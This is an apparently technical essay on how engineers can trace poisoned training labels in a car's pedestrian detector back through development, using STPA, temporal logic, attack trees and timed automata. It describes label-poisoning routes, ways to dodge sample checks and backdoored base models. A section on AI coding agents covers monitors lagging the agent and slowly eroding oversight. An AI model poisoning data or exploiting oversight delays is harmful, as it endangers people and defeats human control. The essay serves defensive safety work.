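| Flaw in the weights | The training engineer trains on the batch | Quarantine and retraining |
| Flaw dormant in the cars | The release manager releases the weights | Quarantine, retraining and new weights in every car |
| Flaw active | The pedestrian in the jacket appears | The same, but too late for this pedestrian |

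The last column is the main reason to draw the state machine. Quarantining the data is a complete remedy only in the first state. In the other states it is part of the remedy, because anything people have already made from the data still has the flaw.

Given the states and events, a program can search for every route to the last row, including any that bypasses the evaluation lead. The search grows quickly as the company retrains the detector. With nine versions, each either clean or flawed and either on the road or not, there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ combinations.

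A second difficulty is that the state machine includes the true state of the weights, which nobody at the company can see while the flaw is dormant. Nobody could follow a rule such as "recall the weights when they enter the dormant state", so the analyst has to tie each response to something people can observe, such as a failed test or a driver's report.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about a sequence of steps. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step", $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some step, now or later", and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) gives rules for translating each type of UCA into this notation. Below, $C$ stands for the context and $a$ for sending the command. Three of the rules, leaving out a clause about the first step, are as follows.

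| Type of UCA | Rule that prevents it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | $\mathsf{G}(C \to \neg a)$ | Never send the command in this context |
| Too late | $\mathsf{G}(\neg C \to \mathsf{X}(C \to a))$ | Send the command at the first step of the context |
| Too early | $\mathsf{G}((\neg C \wedge \mathsf{X}\,C) \to \neg a)$ | Do not send the command in the step just before the context begins |

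A model checker, a program that explores every sequence a state machine allows, can test a design against these rules and print any sequence that breaks one. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes how to turn those sequences into test cases.

Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate a state machine from the rules. For an adaptive cruise control, the machine has four states: sending no command, stopping, accelerating and decelerating. Each state records only which command the controller is sending, so an analyst who wants to represent a dormant flaw has to add it to the machine by hand.

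Their rules suit a controller that sends a command continuously, such as a cruise control, and work less well for one-off decisions. If the engineer admits a batch at step 1 and the label check finishes at step 5, the "too early" rule restricts only step 4, so the sequence passes. The analyst can get around this by rewriting the entry as a "provided" UCA, so that the rule forbids admitting a batch while its label check is unfinished. The "too late" rule has a similar problem because it requires the command at the next step and so cannot allow five days for a recall.

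A rule that spans phases is easier to write looking backwards. "Whenever a model is deployed, its data was verified earlier" becomes

$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{deployed} \to \mathsf{O}\,\textit{verified})$$

where $\mathsf{O}$, read "once", means "at this step or some earlier one". Petzold and von Hanxleden use only forward-looking operators, but one of them, $\mathsf{R}$ ("release", which has nothing to do with releasing a model), gives nearly the same rule. $\textit{verified}\ \mathsf{R}\ \neg\textit{deployed}$ forbids deployment up to and including the step at which someone verifies the data, and forever if nobody does.

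A release manager can apply the backward-looking rule on the day of the release because it refers only to past events. Petzold and von Hanxleden could not build their "too early" rules into the generated machine because a controller would have to know at one step what will be true at the next. No one can ever establish from a log that the company broke a rule such as "the company eventually recalls every flawed model", since a recall forty years from now would satisfy it.

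The weak point in the deployment rule is the word "its". As written, verifying any dataset, even one for another product, permits every later deployment. The analyst has to write one rule for each pair of versions, such as weights version 7 and dataset version 4, using the joins between development and operation to find the pairs. Somebody may also change the dataset after the check. The operator $\mathsf{S}$, "since", covers that case:

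$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{trained}_7 \to (\neg\textit{changed}_4\ \mathsf{S}\ \textit{verified}_4))$$

Version 7 may be trained only if someone has verified dataset version 4 and nobody has changed it since. Even then, the logic can establish only that someone checked the dataset, and a check can miss poisoned labels.

Generating a machine also requires that no two UCAs contradict each other. The UCAs for the batch of partly mislabelled night photographs do, because admitting the batch and rejecting it are both hazardous. The analyst can resolve the contradiction by adding a command to return the batch.

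### Ordered gates in fault and attack trees

Fault trees and attack trees break an unwanted event down into causes, which they combine through *gates*. An ordinary AND gate requires all its causes to occur, in any order. But order matters in the small case, because a jacket that appears before the flawed detector is released does no harm.

Two gates represent the order of causes. With a *priority-AND*, all the causes can occur from the start, but the event follows only if they occur in order from left to right. With a *sequential AND*, each cause becomes possible only after the previous one has succeeded. Analysts were already using the sequential gate informally when *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) defined it formally. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) combines attack trees and fault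 trees, so one diagram can show both accidental failures and deliberate attack steps.

The closest published parallel to a dormant flaw is in *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019), which models the explosion of a SpaceX Falcon 9 in September 2016. In one branch, a manufacturing defect leaves buckles in the liner and carbon wrapping of a pressure vessel, and liquid oxygen later pools in the buckles and becomes trapped. A priority-AND gate requires these events to occur in that order. A sequential-AND gate then adds friction during tests, which ignites the rocket. In another branch, solid oxygen forms because the helium is too cold, or a saboteur puts it there.

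André and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that an accident is more likely than sabotage. They argue that both routes involving an attacker are very expensive, but one costs $1,700 in their model and the other has an unknown cost that could be as low as zero. They assume the unknown cost is high because SpaceX must have secured its launch site. The tree is more useful for showing that a factory defect and a later event can combine, whoever caused the later event.

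For the detector, the sequential gate is the right choice throughout, because training requires the batch, release requires the weights, and the wait for a harmful jacket begins at release. A priority-AND would wrongly exclude the accident if the jacket was already on sale. The jacket event would come before the release, so the gate would not fire, even though another pedestrian could wear the same jacket a week later.

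That mistake arises because each event in these trees can occur at most once. The trees also have no loops, so they cannot show a company that recalls a detector, retrains it on the same bad batch and releases it again. André and colleagues also exclude causes shared between branches, such as one batch that trains both a detector and its backup. Leveson thought much of an STPA analysis would fit into a fault tree, but not the more complex relationships in which causes feed back on one another.

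### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. An event can reset a clock, and a transition can depend on its value, for example "the update reaches the last car between 3 and 5 days after the order". UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for such machines, can then test a requirement like

$$\mathsf{A}\square\,(\textit{flaw in cars} \Rightarrow x \le 31)$$

where clock $x$ starts at the first harmful event. In words, no possible sequence leaves the flaw in any car for more than 31 days after that event. If one does, the tool can print it with its timings.

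André and colleagues translate attack-fault trees into timed automata for a different tool, IMITATOR, which handles unknown durations and costs. The analyst gives each step a minimum time, a maximum time and a cost, leaving some values open, and IMITATOR computes the conditions under which the attack succeeds. For a break-in to an internet-connected device, the wireless route costs the attacker $232. The wired route costs $180 plus the cost of finding an access point, so it is cheaper if finding one costs less than $52. With four unknowns, each computation took between 1 and 9 seconds. A car company could use the same technique to find which combinations of response times would meet a limit.

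The speed depends on the trees having no loops, which guarantees that the calculation ends. Timed automata with unknown values don't have this guarantee in general, and a pipeline that retrains its models has loops. The calculation also needs justifiable durations. A company may know how long an update takes, but it can't put an upper limit on how long a flaw stays dormant when an attacker chooses the trigger. If the analyst sets no limits on that time, the tool will correctly report that harm could begin on the day of release.

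Timed automata are therefore most useful for the period after the trigger, when the company is trying to respond in time. An attack tree alone does not represent the defenders. *Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata* models the attacker and defender separately, with profiles in which the attacker chooses actions probabilistically. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) combines attack trees that include the sequential gate with playbooks, the procedures that responders follow after an intrusion.

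### The response as a slow control loop

A recall is a control action that depends on feedback from the road, and each part of the loop takes time. Someone has to *detect* that something is wrong, *diagnose* the cause, *decide* what to do and *roll back* the weights. Suppose these take 14, 10, 2 and 5 days, counting from the first harmful event, and that a harmful event is one in which a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. The jacket worn by one pedestrian in a million would cause about 0.1 of these a day across the fleet. The expected number before the fix takes effect is

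$$0.1 \times (14 + 10 + 2 + 5) = 0.1 \times 31 = 3.1$$

or about three more. If the events are independent, there is a 20 per cent chance of five or more. If the driver fails to intervene in one case out of ten, as before, the chance of at least one further accident is about 27 per cent.

Cutting the decision time from two days to one prevents 0.1 events on average, while cutting the detection time from 14 days to seven prevents 0.7. To expect no more than one further event, the company has to complete the whole response within 10 days, which is less time than detection alone now takes.

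Two weeks may also be optimistic. At 0.1 events a day, the company would have only one or two more reports by then, and it might attribute them to bad luck. If engineers need five reports before they see a pattern, four more events must occur after the first, however rare the flaw is. The remaining 17 days bring the expected number of events after the first to $4 + 1.7 = 5.7$. Better analysis of each report, such as checking whether the detector saw the pedestrian at all, would help more than a faster update.

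The company could instead roll back before it finishes the diagnosis. That would cut the response to 21 days and prevent one event on average, but only if the older weights are safe. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) applies STPA to systems in which an outer loop changes the configuration of an inner one. It separates configurations that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions from those that are safe only in some. Version 6 of the detector is probably in the second group. It may not match the configuration now in the cars, and its training data may have included the same batch, which the company can check quickly only if it has kept the records.

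All these figures assume a constant rate. An attacker who hears of the recall might use the trigger as often as possible in the remaining days, and a flaw triggered by a date could affect the whole fleet before anyone detected it.

### Correct commands that arrive too late

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined this problem on a much shorter timescale. They analysed a hypothetical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, and asked how its oversight could fail. One of their UCAs is that the safety team gives the command to kill an instance of the agent after it has produced harmful outputs. The command is correct and the agent obeys it, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

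Their causes correspond closely to the stages of a recall:

| Cause of the late command | In the AI company | In the car company |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | A warning sits in a queue or gets lost | Drivers' reports reach the wrong department |
| Procedural delay | The safety team sees the need to act, but approval takes too long | A committee that must approve recalls meets monthly |
| Harm that has already spread | Automated systems pick up bad code before the kill command | Version 7 has already labelled images for training version 8 |

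The last cause is the most troublesome for a cross-phase analysis, because even a perfect recall of version 7 would still leave the flaw in version 8.

One hazard on their list is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Published descriptions of monitoring at AI companies suggest how this could happen. Where they give a figure, human review comes about 30 minutes after the agent finishes an interaction, and a monitor's risk score may arrive after a reviewer has already accepted the code. The matching constraint has three parts: keep oversight fast enough, slow the agent down or hold back its outputs if oversight falls behind, and stop and audit the agent if losses have occurred. The first part is loosely worded, since it requires a delay to be "shorter" than a speed. A more exact version would require that overseers can stop an action before it does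 damage.

No recall can meet that standard, because a car has perhaps a second to brake. A second sensor has to protect each pedestrian, and the recall can only reduce the number who need that protection. A staged release can slow the rollout by sending the new weights to 1 per cent of cars for the first month. That limits the early harm, but it would rarely reveal the jacket flaw, because the expected number of harmful events in that month is only 0.03.

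Carlucci and colleagues also found that published safety frameworks identify an executive who can authorize temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model's use. Companies may well have assigned that power internally. If they haven't, the two-day figure for the decision is too low.

This evidence comes from reasoning about public documents, not from measured delays. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to draft about 250 scenarios, which they checked, and another to group them into general causes. They present the results as candidates for companies to test against their own operations.

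### Slow erosion of safeguards

Response times and checks change over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how oversight could weaken over months through changes that each seem reasonable. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, permission exceptions accumulate, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the code grows. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so several may weaken at once.

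System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, models such changes using three building blocks. In a *reinforcing loop*, a change causes more of the same change. In a *balancing loop*, a change causes a response that counteracts it. A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect.

Leveson built a model of this kind for the public water system in Ontario. In the model, pressure to cut budgets reduces government oversight, which weakens inspection and operator training. Accidents eventually create pressure to restore oversight, forming the balancing loop. But accidents come long after the cuts, and until then the cuts appear harmless, which encourages more of them.

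In May 2000, after heavy rain, bacteria entered the water supply of Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,600 people. Some 2,300 became ill and seven died. One well was shallow and open to contamination from the surface. Regulators knew this when they approved it in 1979, but they set no special conditions. By 1992 they routinely attached conditions to new approvals, and from 1994 they required continuous monitoring of wells like this one, but they had no programme for applying either change to existing wells. Leveson writes that automatic monitors and shut-off valves would have prevented the deaths. A company repeats the regulators' omission if it introduces a better label check for new detectors but never applies it to the data behind versions already on the road.

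As a rough example of erosion, suppose managers cut the data engineer's random check of 100 photographs per batch by 10 per cent after every quarter without an incident. After two incident-free years, the sample is down to 43, and the chance of missing all 50 poisoned labels in a batch of 10,000 has risen from about 60 to 81 per cent. No single cut looks like an unsafe control action, and a dormant flaw prolongs the period without incidents, which allows further cuts.

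Leveson warns that modelling the dynamics of an entire system is usually impractical, so analysts have to choose the parts that matter. The simulation tools treat every variable as continuous, which suits a quantity such as the amount of oversight better than a single event such as the release of version 7. Analysts often have to guess the strength of each link, such as how much one accident changes a budget. A model like this can show which safeguards are likely to weaken but not when they will fail. It is useful for choosing what to monitor, such as the number of photographs checked per batch, which the car company could plot every quarter.

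## Building the chain from a field hazard back to a poisoning action

A recall can only limit how long a flaw stays on the road. To prevent the next one, a company has to know which decisions let this flaw through and what information the people who made them lacked. An analyst can find this out by starting at the car and working backwards, one control loop at a time, until the remaining causes lie outside the company. The result is a *cross-phase chain*, a linked series of loss scenarios that runs from a hazard in use back to a control action in development.

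### Working backwards

1. Start from an unsafe control action (UCA) in operation, such as the braking unit not providing Brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path.
2. Write its loss scenarios.
3. Where the cause is a flawed control algorithm or process model, name the artefact that carries the flaw, including its version.
4. List the development control actions that set or approved that artefact, latest first.
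5. Write a UCA for each of those actions, with a context that was already true at the time, and then its loss scenarios.
6. If a scenario depends on an earlier artefact, return to step 4 with that artefact. Continue until the cause is something an outsider can do.

Step 4 includes approvals because several people usually had a chance to stop the flaw. The training run determines what the weights contain, but the evaluation lead and the release manager could each have rejected them. The analyst uses the training run's scenario to explain how the flaw got in and the approval scenarios to explain why nobody caught it.

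For step 2, Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", in place of scenarios. They call this the most common mistake and say that such a list hides how factors combine. "Mislabelled photographs" would be one such factor. The photographs do harm only if the data engineer's check and the evaluators both miss them.

Most of the extra work comes after step 3, where an ordinary analysis would end. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) analyses emergency braking for a car that needs no driver. One cause it lists for a missing brake command is an image-processing fault that keeps the system from identifying an object that is too close. The paper does not trace the fault to its origin, and it rules out one possible origin by assuming that there are no manufacturing defects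 and that quality-checked components work correctly. A cross-phase analyst would treat the quality check as a control action that somebody may have performed badly.

Within the STPA literature, Thomas (2023) criticises backward search in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* and recommends a top-down search, in which analysts define a small number of high-level scenarios and then refine them. He wants a method that handles more complexity, depends less on who does the analysis and lets reviewers find gaps. His *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) keeps the aim of giving scenarios a formal structure, like that of a UCA. Analysts can combine the two kinds of search. They have to go backwards from one phase to the previous one, because the artefacts lead that way, but they can work top-down within each loop, starting from broad possibilities such as "the feedback was wrong" and "the controller ignored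 correct feedback".

### Where to stop and what to merge

A branch of the search ends when it reaches an act by someone the company has no authority over, such as a labeller at the photograph supplier. The company can't forbid that act, but it can decide what to accept from the supplier.

The rule applies to each scenario separately. An intruder on the storage server could add photographs to the training files, so an outsider can already influence the command to start training. The intruder's branch ends there, but the analyst has to follow the other scenarios for the same UCA back to the admission of the data to reach the data engineer.

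Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, use a similar rule for attack trees, refining each attack until the attacker exploits a vulnerability in a specific component. These end points make up the *attack surface*, the places where an attacker can get at the system.

Different branches often lead back to the same decision. Two chains can merge when they reach the same control action, on the same version of the same artefact, in the same context. The analyst writes that UCA once, with its scenarios, and cites its identifier in every later chain. Chains through versions 7 and 8 of the weights stay separate at the weights, but merge at the dataset if both versions were trained on dataset version 4.

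Sharma and colleagues dealt with repetition differently. They drafted twelve scenarios and found that the causal factors began to repeat after three, so they kept only the basic scenarios and dropped the detailed ones, including those arising from feedback problems. That may have been reasonable for one embedded system, but in a cross-phase chain, omitting the feedback problems would leave most of the links unexplained.

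In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues identified general causes such as delayed feedback. Knowing these causes helps a company find a remedy that suits many loops, but it doesn't help the company trace a flaw, because delayed feedback can affect two decisions that share no files.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company makes a camera-based emergency braking system. Its detector is trained on dataset version 4, which has 100,000 photographs, including a batch of 10,000 bought from a supplier. Someone at the supplier has changed the labels on 50 photographs of pedestrians in a patterned jacket from "pedestrian" to "background". The data engineer admits the batch on day 0. Training starts on day 20, the evaluation lead approves the detector on day 35, and the release manager releases it on day 60.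 On day 210, a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in the jacket.

The losses are still L-1 (death or serious injury) and L-2 (damage), and the hazard is still H-1 (a car too close to something). The four artefacts are the bought-in batch (A-1), dataset version 4 (A-2), weights version 7 (A-3) and the test report on those weights (A-4). In every development entry below, the data or weights are for a braking detector.

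| Link and day | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Artefact behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, day 210 | UCA-1: The braking unit does not provide Brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path [H-1] | LS-1: The unit's stored value is "road clear" because the detector labelled a pedestrian in a patterned jacket as background | A-3 |
| 2, day 60 | UCA-2: The release manager provides Release when the weights miss pedestrians in patterned jackets [H-1] | LS-2: The manager believes the weights are sound because the test report records a pass | A-4 |
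| 3, day 35 | UCA-3: The evaluation lead provides Approve when the detector misses pedestrians in patterned jackets [H-1] | LS-3: The test images come from dataset version 4, so the detector's mistakes agree with the wrong labels and count as correct | A-2 |
| 4, day 20 | UCA-4: The training engineer provides Start training when some pedestrians in the dataset carry the label "background" [H-1] | LS-4: The engineer believes the labels are sound because the batch has the status "admitted" | A-2 |
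| 5, day 0 | UCA-5: The data engineer provides Admit when some pedestrians in the batch carry the label "background" [H-1] | LS-5: The engineer checks 100 photographs at random and sees none of the 50 wrong labels | A-1 |

The chain ends with PA-1, the poisoning action, in which someone at the supplier changes the labels before day 0. PA-1 has no row in the table because it is a cause of UCA-5, not a UCA.

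Link 3 is the least obvious. The company set aside one photograph in ten for testing, a common practice, so about five of the poisoned photographs went into the test set and 45 into training. When the detector labels the pedestrians in those five as background, it matches the test set's labels, so its score goes up. The Milstar and SolarWinds checks had the same weakness, because the reference already contained the flaw.

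Each controller in the table acted sensibly on the information it had. The next table lists the missing information and gives one constraint for each link in the chain.

| Link | Missing feedback | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The braking unit has no view of the road except through the camera | SC-1: The braking unit must provide Brake when a radar detects an object in the car's path, whatever label the detector gives it |
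| 2 | The test report has no entry for who labelled the test images | SC-2: The release manager must not release weights if any test image has only its supplier's label |
| 3 | The evaluation lead has no second set of labels for the test images | SC-3: The evaluation lead must not approve a detector until a second contractor has relabelled the test images and someone has examined every disagreement |
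| 4 | The status "admitted" does not include how many labels anyone checked | SC-4: The training engineer must not start training until a second contractor has relabelled the final training files and someone has settled every disagreement |
| 5 | A sample of 100 is too small to reveal 50 wrong labels among 10,000 | SC-5: The data engineer must not admit a bought-in batch before checking 580 of its photographs, chosen at random |

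The number in SC-5 comes from a short calculation. If the engineer checks $n$ photographs out of 10,000, the chance of missing all 50 wrong labels is roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^{50}$$

This is about 60 per cent for $n = 100$ and 5 per cent for $n = 580$. An attacker who needed only ten wrong labels would still go undetected in the larger sample more than half the time.

SC-3 needs its last clause for a similar reason. Five errors among 10,000 test images are an error rate of 0.05 per cent, so an evaluation lead who looked only at the overall score would still approve the detector. To find the problem, someone has to look at the five photographs and notice the jackets.

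An analyst at the company could write the same chain before day 0, without waiting for an accident, by using planned dates instead of actual ones and "some pedestrians" instead of the jacket.

### Running the chain forwards

Working backwards yields a plausible story. To find out whether the story could happen, the analyst starts again from the poisoning action and asks at each link whether the state described there could produce the next one. For the invented case, the questions are these:

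1. Could the wrong labels get past the data engineer? With a sample of 100, they would about 60 per cent of the time.
2. Could 45 wrong labels among 90,000 training photographs teach a detector to ignore the jacket? No document can settle this. The finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents are enough concerns language models, so the company would have to doctor 45 photographs, train a detector on them and show it the jacket.
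3. Could the detector pass its evaluation? It could, because the only test images with the jacket have the wrong label.
4. Did the release manager release the weights that the evaluation lead had tested? If somebody fine-tuned them between day 35 and day 60, the test report describes another detector and the analyst has to add a link.
5. Could the missed pedestrian lead to H-1? It could if the camera is the unit's only source of information about the road.

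If the experiment in the second question fails, the chain breaks at link 4. The analyst should record how many doctored photographs the company tried, because an attacker might use more.

The forward pass also finds hazards that a backward search starting from the brakes would miss. At each artefact, the analyst lists everything that uses it. Suppose the car's cruise control also uses weights version 7. The analyst then adds an unsafe control action, UCA-7, in which the cruise control provides Accelerate while a pedestrian is in the car's path.

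New constraints need the same forward check, because they can cause problems of their own. Under SC-1, the car might brake for a radar echo from a metal bridge while a lorry follows close behind, which is one of the braking unit's other UCAs. The analyst can also make a logical error when inverting a UCA into a constraint. In their case study of a steel mill, Altawairqi and Maarek identify it as unsafe for a computer not to open a water valve when the hot air valve closes. Their constraint is that the computer must *not* open the water valve, which requires the unsafe behaviour instead of preventing it. This mistake is easy to make, but reading each constraint forwards to its hazard should catch it.

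### Which constraint cuts the most chains

Each of the five constraints can break the chain in the invented case. To choose among them, the analyst needs to know how many other chains each would break, so the case needs a few more chains.

Three operational UCAs depend on the detector. They are UCA-1, UCA-7 and UCA-6, in which the braking unit provides Brake too late to stop short of the pedestrian. Suppose that flaws can get into the weights by four routes:

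- an attacker at the supplier changes labels;
- a careless labeller at the supplier makes the same mistakes honestly;
- an intruder adds mislabelled photographs to the training files after the company has set aside its test images (UCA-8, starting training on files that nobody admitted);
- the training engineer starts from a published base model that already has a backdoor (UCA-9).

Each route can lead to each of the three operational UCAs, which makes 12 chains.

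| Constraint | Routes it can block | Chains cut | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-1, radar for the brakes | All four, for UCA-1 and UCA-6 only | 8 | A radar in every car |
| SC-2, release only with independent test labels | Attacker and careless labeller | 6 | A check of the test report, after someone has done the relabelling |
| SC-3, relabelled test images | Attacker and careless labeller | 6 | 10,000 photographs |
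| SC-4, relabelled training files | Attacker, careless labeller and intruder | 9 | 90,000 photographs |
| SC-5, larger sample at admission | Attacker and careless labeller | 6 | 580 photographs per batch |

SC-4 cuts the most chains, nine out of 12. It outperforms SC-5 partly because it relabels the final training files, and so also catches photographs that arrive after SC-5's check at admission, provided that nobody changes the files between the relabelling and the start of training.

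The best pair is SC-4 and SC-1. Together they block 11 chains and leave only the one in which a backdoor from the base model makes the cruise control accelerate. Adding SC-2, SC-3 or SC-5 to SC-4 blocks no further chains, because SC-4 already blocks the routes they cover. They may still be worth having as backups, and SC-5 is far cheaper than the rest.

These counts depend on how the analyst sets up the case. If the cruise control did not use the detector, there would be eight chains, and SC-1 would cut all eight while SC-4 would cut six. A broader version of SC-1, covering every unit that relies on the detector, would cut all 12 chains in the original case. But everything would then depend on the radar, which may miss a pedestrian standing beside a parked car. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would plausibly derive different control structures and hazards from the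 same material, so two teams could also rank the same five constraints differently.

The word "cut" also overstates what the constraints do. SC-5 misses 50 wrong labels one time in 20, and relabelling doesn't help when the label is correct but the image has been altered. The count is most useful for finding constraints that cover the same routes, and routes that no constraint covers.

### Attack trees at the links

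In the last part of the search, from UCA-5 to the poisoning action, the analyst has to work out how an attacker could influence the batch. Security engineers often use attack trees for this.

In the MIT master's thesis *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems*, Sidhu (2019) used such trees within STPA-Sec. The thesis covers the loading area of an open-pit mine, where a person operates the shovel and the haul truck drives itself. Sidhu chose one control action, the "autonomous-stop" that the shovel operator sends to the truck, and identified when it would be unsafe or insecure. Each unsafe or insecure control action became the goal at the top of a modified attack tree, and the branches provided the loss scenarios. Sidhu then derived security requirements for the shovel and the truck from these scenarios and their recommended remedies.

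Sidhu concluded that attack trees filled a gap in STPA by making the writing of scenarios structured and traceable. He also judged that STPA-Sec with attack trees did better than any single method in SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicles, on its process and on the quality and number of threats it found. However, the comparison covers only one control action and one subsystem of a working mine, and two methods together have an obvious advantage over one in the number of threats found. His point about structure is more persuasive, because the fourth step of STPA gives an analyst little help in deciding what an attacker would try.

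The same arrangement works for a link in development. A small tree for UCA-5 might be:

- The data engineer admits a batch with wrong pedestrian labels. Both of these have to happen:
  - Wrong labels get into the batch. Any one of these is enough:
    - the attacker bribes a labeller
    - the attacker breaks into the supplier's labelling software
    - the attacker gets work as a freelance labeller
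  - The engineer's check misses them. Either of these is enough:
    - the attacker changes too few labels for a small sample to catch
    - the attacker learns in advance which photographs the engineer will check

The last line goes beyond the earlier analysis. If the engineer always opens the first 100 files, the supplier's staff may know it, and checking 580 files instead would not help as long as the attacker avoided them. SC-5 should therefore require the engineer to choose the sample after the batch arrives.

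The tree can't represent a careless labeller, who isn't pursuing a goal, so it should supplement the loss scenarios for an unsafe control action without replacing them.

Altawairqi and Maarek instead start their trees from the attacker's intentions, which are all that the top tier contains. In the middle tier, the analyst asks how the attacker could pursue each intention by tampering with each element of a control loop (the controller, actuator, controlled process and sensor). The bottom tier contains the concrete exploits. The trees can also include defences, which become security constraints. Altawairqi and Maarek also suggest attaching a profile of the attacker's skills and motives to narrow the analysis.

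Their example is the 2014 attack on a German steel mill, where intruders gained access by phishing email and left the operators unable to shut down a blast furnace. The approach suits that attack because the intruders wanted to do physical damage and acted on the plant directly. It is harder to apply to a supplier's employee who changes 50 labels and may not know which company will buy them. Sidhu's starting point fits a cross-phase chain better, because the analyst already has the UCA and doesn't have to guess at a motive. *Merging Safety and Cybersecurity Analysis in Product Design* (Suo et al., 2018) likewise builds a hierarchical attack tree for an automated-driving system, in which each cyber threat can be traced to a high-level hazardous event.

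It seems best to build a separate, small tree for each UCA that an outsider can influence. A single tree from the missed pedestrian down to the bribed labeller would mix the company's mistakes with the attacker's steps, making it hard to see which of them the company could prevent.

### Whether this is a chain of events

Leveson developed STAMP partly because she rejects modeling accidents as chains of events, and a table with five dated links closely resembles such a chain.

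Leveson's example in the STPA handbook is a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in and causes corrosion, the corrosion weakens the metal, the tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments damage nearby equipment. Someone who sees the accident as a chain of events will try to remove one of the events or put a barrier between two of them. Leveson objects that this model works only if each event depends only on the events immediately before it, with no feedback loops or other indirect influences. Calculating a probability for the whole chain also requires treating each failure as random, but software and people do not fail at random.

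Barriers have also failed in some well-known disasters. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), faulty design and maintenance defeated the redundancy in the blowout preventer at the Macondo oil well. At the Bhopal chemical plant, poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many layers of defence, and some protective features, such as refrigeration, had been turned off.

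The invented case shows how the objection applies to poisoned data. Described as a chain of events, the case would be "wrong labels, flawed weights, missed pedestrian", and the natural response would be to add another barrier, perhaps a second round of tests before release. If the testers used the same test images, the detector would pass again. An engineer might also underestimate the chance that both the sample and the evaluation miss the flaw, by estimating that the sample misses it 60 per cent of the time and the evaluation 10 per cent, then multiplying to get 6 per cent. But the evaluation relies on the labels that the sample was meant to check, so if the sample misses the wrong labels, the evaluation will almost certainly miss the flaw too, and the true figure is close to 60 per cent.

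Each link in a cross-phase chain is a control loop with a controller, a command, a false belief, some missing feedback and a constraint that nobody had imposed. An analyst who fills in the column for missing feedback finds that links 3 and 5 both depend on the supplier's labels, and therefore calls for independent labels instead of another round of tests. The analyst orders the loops by date but doesn't treat an earlier loop as a complete explanation of a later one.

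This answers most of the objection, though the table still leaves out influences that act on several links at once. Suppose that the head of data, under pressure to save money, set the sample at 100 photographs and decided against buying separate test images. That decision weakened both link 3 and link 5, but it appears in neither row. The analyst should add the head of data to the development structure as a controller above both, with a UCA such as "approves a labelling budget that leaves no money for independent labels". Carlucci and colleagues set aside fault trees and event trees for a related reason. These methods assume an identifiable triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one. Similarly, a safeguard that erodes over two years won't fit in a row with a single date.

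### How quickly the chains multiply

STPA produces long lists even when it covers only one phase. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 UCAs, one of each of the four types per action, and 320 loss scenarios. Real analyses can produce more UCAs per action. In *STPA Systems Approach to Scenario Generation*, Khastgir (2021) reported 70 UCAs from 12 control actions for a driverless pod, or nearly six per action.

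Adding phases makes the chains multiply. Suppose there are $k$ phases with $u$ unsafe control actions in each, and every UCA has $b$ loss scenarios, each of which leads back to one UCA in the phase before or, in the earliest phase, to an outsider. The number of complete chains is

$$u \times b^{k}$$

With four UCAs per phase, three scenarios for each and five phases, that comes to $4 \times 3^5 = 972$ chains. An analyst who wrote each one out separately, sharing only the parts already written on the way back, would need $4 \times (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) = 1{,}452$ scenarios. With merging, the analyst writes the scenarios for each UCA once, however many chains lead to it, and the total is

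$$u \times b \times k = 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$$

A sixth phase, such as a final fine-tune, would triple the number of chains to 2,916 but add only 12 scenarios to write.

The saving is smaller but still useful in the invented case. Written out in full, the 12 chains contain 54 entries for unsafe control actions, but only nine distinct actions. The chains that start at the supplier have five links each, and the others have four.

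Merging reduces the writing, but all 972 chains still exist, and a program can count how many pass through each UCA without listing them. Careless merging can leave a UCA too narrow for some of its chains. For example, a UCA that mentions only pedestrian labels is enough for the brakes, but the cruise control also has to recognize vehicles, so the shared entry would not cover a batch with mislabelled lorries. Whenever analysts add a chain to an existing UCA, they have to check that the UCA's context covers it.

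Even 60 scenarios may be more than a small team can act on. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a case study on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, proposes ranking UCAs because STPA yields a "massive number of results". Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank theirs, arguing that estimating severity and likelihood would require operating data that AI companies do not publish. The maker of a braking system can better estimate the likelihood of accidental errors because it can measure how often its labellers make mistakes, but it has no comparable figure for attacks. A team could reasonably start with the artefacts that most products share, such as dataset version 4, and postpone a branch only when the forward check has found a link that does not hold.

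## Keeping the trace from a poisoning action to a field hazard

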